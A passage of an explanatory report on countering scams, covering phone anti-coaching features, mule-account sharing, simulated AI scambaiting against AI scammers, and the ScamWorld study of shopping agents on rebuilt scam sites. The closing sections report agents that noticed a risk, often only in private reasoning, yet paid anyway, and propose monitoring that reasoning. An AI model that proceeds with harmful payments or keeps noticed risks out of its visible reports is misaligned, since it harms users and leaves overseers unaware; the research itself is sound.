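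This would probably have saved Aliyah, whose caller had faked her branch's number. It should work equally well against a human and an AI, because the phone checks where the call came from, however convincing the caller is. But the customer must have the bank's app and be signed in to it, and only Revolut, Itaú and Nubank took part at first. The feature can't help with a romance scam carried out by text message or a caller who doesn't appear to be the bank. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, quotes a Banco do Brasil executive who says the collaboration with Google has delivered "meaningful results", but gives no figures.

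Pogorelec also reports that Android now blanks out payment screens in Chrome when the user is sharing their screen, as it already did in ordinary apps. A coach who can't see the screen has to rely on the victim's description of it, but the victim can still make the payment.

Google's more general scam detection checks the conversation itself for signs of fraud. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* explains that the feature is off by default for calls and never runs on calls with saved contacts. These limits protect privacy, but they exclude people who never turn the feature on and victims who have saved the scammer as a contact.

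Apple's *Meet Trust Insights* introduces an iOS 27 feature that lets a payment app check whether someone is probably coaching the user. The phone analyses timing, interaction patterns and basic sensor data, but not the content of messages, photos or emails. The app receives a result of "unknown", "medium" or "high".

This signal doesn't depend on the customer's honesty, unlike the direct questions that Mr A's bank asked him. Suppose a "high" result appeared for half of coached payments and 1% of genuine ones. If the bank had put the risk of fraud at 1 in 200, a "high" result would raise it to about 1 in 5.

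Those rates are invented, because Apple gives no accuracy figures. Apple advises apps not to block a payment on this signal alone, and suggests a warning and a delay. The scam may therefore be detected without relying on the victim's judgement, but the victim still decides whether to pay. Users have to give permission for the feature and can switch it off, though Apple may delay the switch-off in case a scammer has talked them into it.

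Apple's advice is inconsistent. The video tells developers never to treat "unknown" as low risk, but the sample code in Apple's written documentation, *Trust Insights*, lets a user skip a check when the answer is "unknown". A bank that copied the code could make it easier for a victim to pay when the phone has failed to detect the coaching.

### Finding the accounts that receive the money

However persuasive an AI is, the money has to reach an account, and the receiving provider can look for mule accounts without the victim's help. UK fraud rates also fell most at receiving providers after the refund rule.

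More scams could make mule accounts easier to find. If criminals persuade twice as many people to pay but can't recruit more mules, each account receives twice as many payments. Under the earlier assumptions about the student's account, doubling the number of other victims from three to six would raise the chance of a report within a day from 27% to 47%. The advantage disappears if AI also helps criminals recruit twice as many mules.

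Banks can warn each other about accounts used in scams. If Carol's bank reports the student's account at three o'clock, other banks can block their customers' payments to it at four, even if a scammer has coached those customers perfectly. Banks could also tell each other when they refuse a payment, which might have stopped Vern from sending his NZ$26,000 through a second bank. They need a quick way to correct mistakes, though, because wrongly listing an account could leave an honest person unable to receive wages.

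Sharing also has to cover accounts beyond the first one that receives the money. Frontier Economics describes "second-generation" mule accounts, which receive money from other mule accounts rather than directly from victims. Victims don't name these accounts in their complaints, so banks can find them only by tracing transfers between accounts.

All this depends on someone recognising the first suspicious payment before the criminals abandon the account, which is unlikely in a slow investment scam.

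### AI that poses as a victim

Banks wouldn't have to wait for a complaint if they could get the account details from scammers. In scambaiting, someone pretends to be a victim, keeps the scammer talking and tries to learn where to send the money. An AI can do this in thousands of conversations. Satyam and colleagues cite an earlier deployment that held more than 2,600 conversations with real scammers. About 32% of the more developed conversations produced this information, after about ten exchanges on average.

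Their own study is a simulation of what happens when the scammer is an AI too. The scammer doesn't know whether it is talking to a victim or to bait, and it revises its estimate after each message using Bayes' rule:

new chance of a real victim = (v × p) ÷ (v × p + b × (1 − p))

Here p is the scammer's current estimate of the chance that it is talking to a real victim, and v and b are the chances that a real victim and a baiting AI would have sent that message. Suppose the scammer is 70% sure that it has found a victim, then gets an odd reply that 20% of victims and 40% of baiting AIs would send. Its confidence falls to 54%. If it becomes doubtful enough, it leaves before revealing an account.

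In the simulation, scamming stopped being profitable when baiting AIs made up 55% to 60% of the scammer's contacts. That would take 1.2 to 1.5 baiting AIs for every real person scammers contact, which looks unrealistic for a bank or phone company acting alone. Banks could learn useful information with a much smaller share of baiting AIs. The number of accounts exposed was highest when baiting AIs made up about 45% of contacts, because above that level scammers grew so wary that they left too early.

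This defence weakens when an AI scammer can reach more people. When the researchers spread the same number of baiting AIs over eight times as many contacts, the scammer held nearly four times as many conversations before it ran out of mule accounts. It also earned almost twice as much per conversation, so its total earnings rose about sevenfold.

The researchers also conclude that the defence gains an advantage if both sides improve at the same pace. But in the comparison behind this claim, the baiting AI's skill at imitating victims is always higher than the scammer's skill at spotting it, for example 0.75 against 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1. The comparison therefore shows that better imitation helps, but not which side would have the advantage if the two skills were equal.

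Scambaiting also serves a different purpose when the scammer is an AI. Volunteers have traditionally tried to waste scammers' time, but running an AI for longer costs almost nothing. Mule accounts are still scarce, so a baiting AI is useful mainly when it obtains their details and a bank acts on them quickly. The simulation probably overstates this benefit, because its scammers start with 50 accounts and can't get any more.

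### When an AI agent makes the payment

Some customers now let AI agents shop and pay for them, so a scammer may have to deceive the agent instead of the person. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The agents ran on six current models, mostly cheaper versions. Depending on the model, the agents completed the harmful step in 11% to 35% of the tasks.

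The agents went along with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

The agents recognised 97% of the scam sites when the researchers simply asked whether a site was a scam, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these failures. In 45% of the cases where an agent fell for a scam, it had already mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said wouldn't count towards the rent, and then paid it. Like Mrs B, these agents noticed the problem and carried on, usually explaining that the user had asked them to complete the task.

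For three of the models, adding the warning "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details" to the user's request cut the share of tasks in which the agents fell for the scam from about 28% to about 4%. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible changed the share by only 1 percentage point. The British app experiment similarly found that its buttons had more effect than its loss messages.

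The warning also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed on legitimate sites by 3 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 53 such sites, but even a small effect matters when most sites are legitimate. If 1 site in 1,000 were a scam, the warning would block about 125 legitimate purchases or bookings for each scam it prevented. An agent could reduce that number by asking the customer about a doubtful payment instead of giving up.

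Where the warning appears may matter as much as its wording. In this experiment it was part of the user's own request, which agents have good reason to trust, whereas some of Squire's AI buyers ignored a warning that came from the seller. Agents should also become less habituated to warnings than people do, because an agent that starts each task afresh doesn't remember earlier ones.

Developers could also stop some payments without relying on the agent's decision. A system could check the agent's private reasoning for risks it has noticed, then pause the payment and ask the customer. In 164 of the 220 cases where an agent had noticed a specific risk, it mentioned the risk only in its private reasoning, so a system that checked only its visible messages would have missed it.

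The fake websites couldn't answer the agent's objections, and the researchers had made sure that a warning sign was visible before each payment. A scammer's AI that could answer those objections would be a harder test. Even a careful agent might not protect someone like Carol. If Daniel convinces her that her savings are in danger, she will tell the agent to move them, and agents tend to treat the user's instructions as permission.
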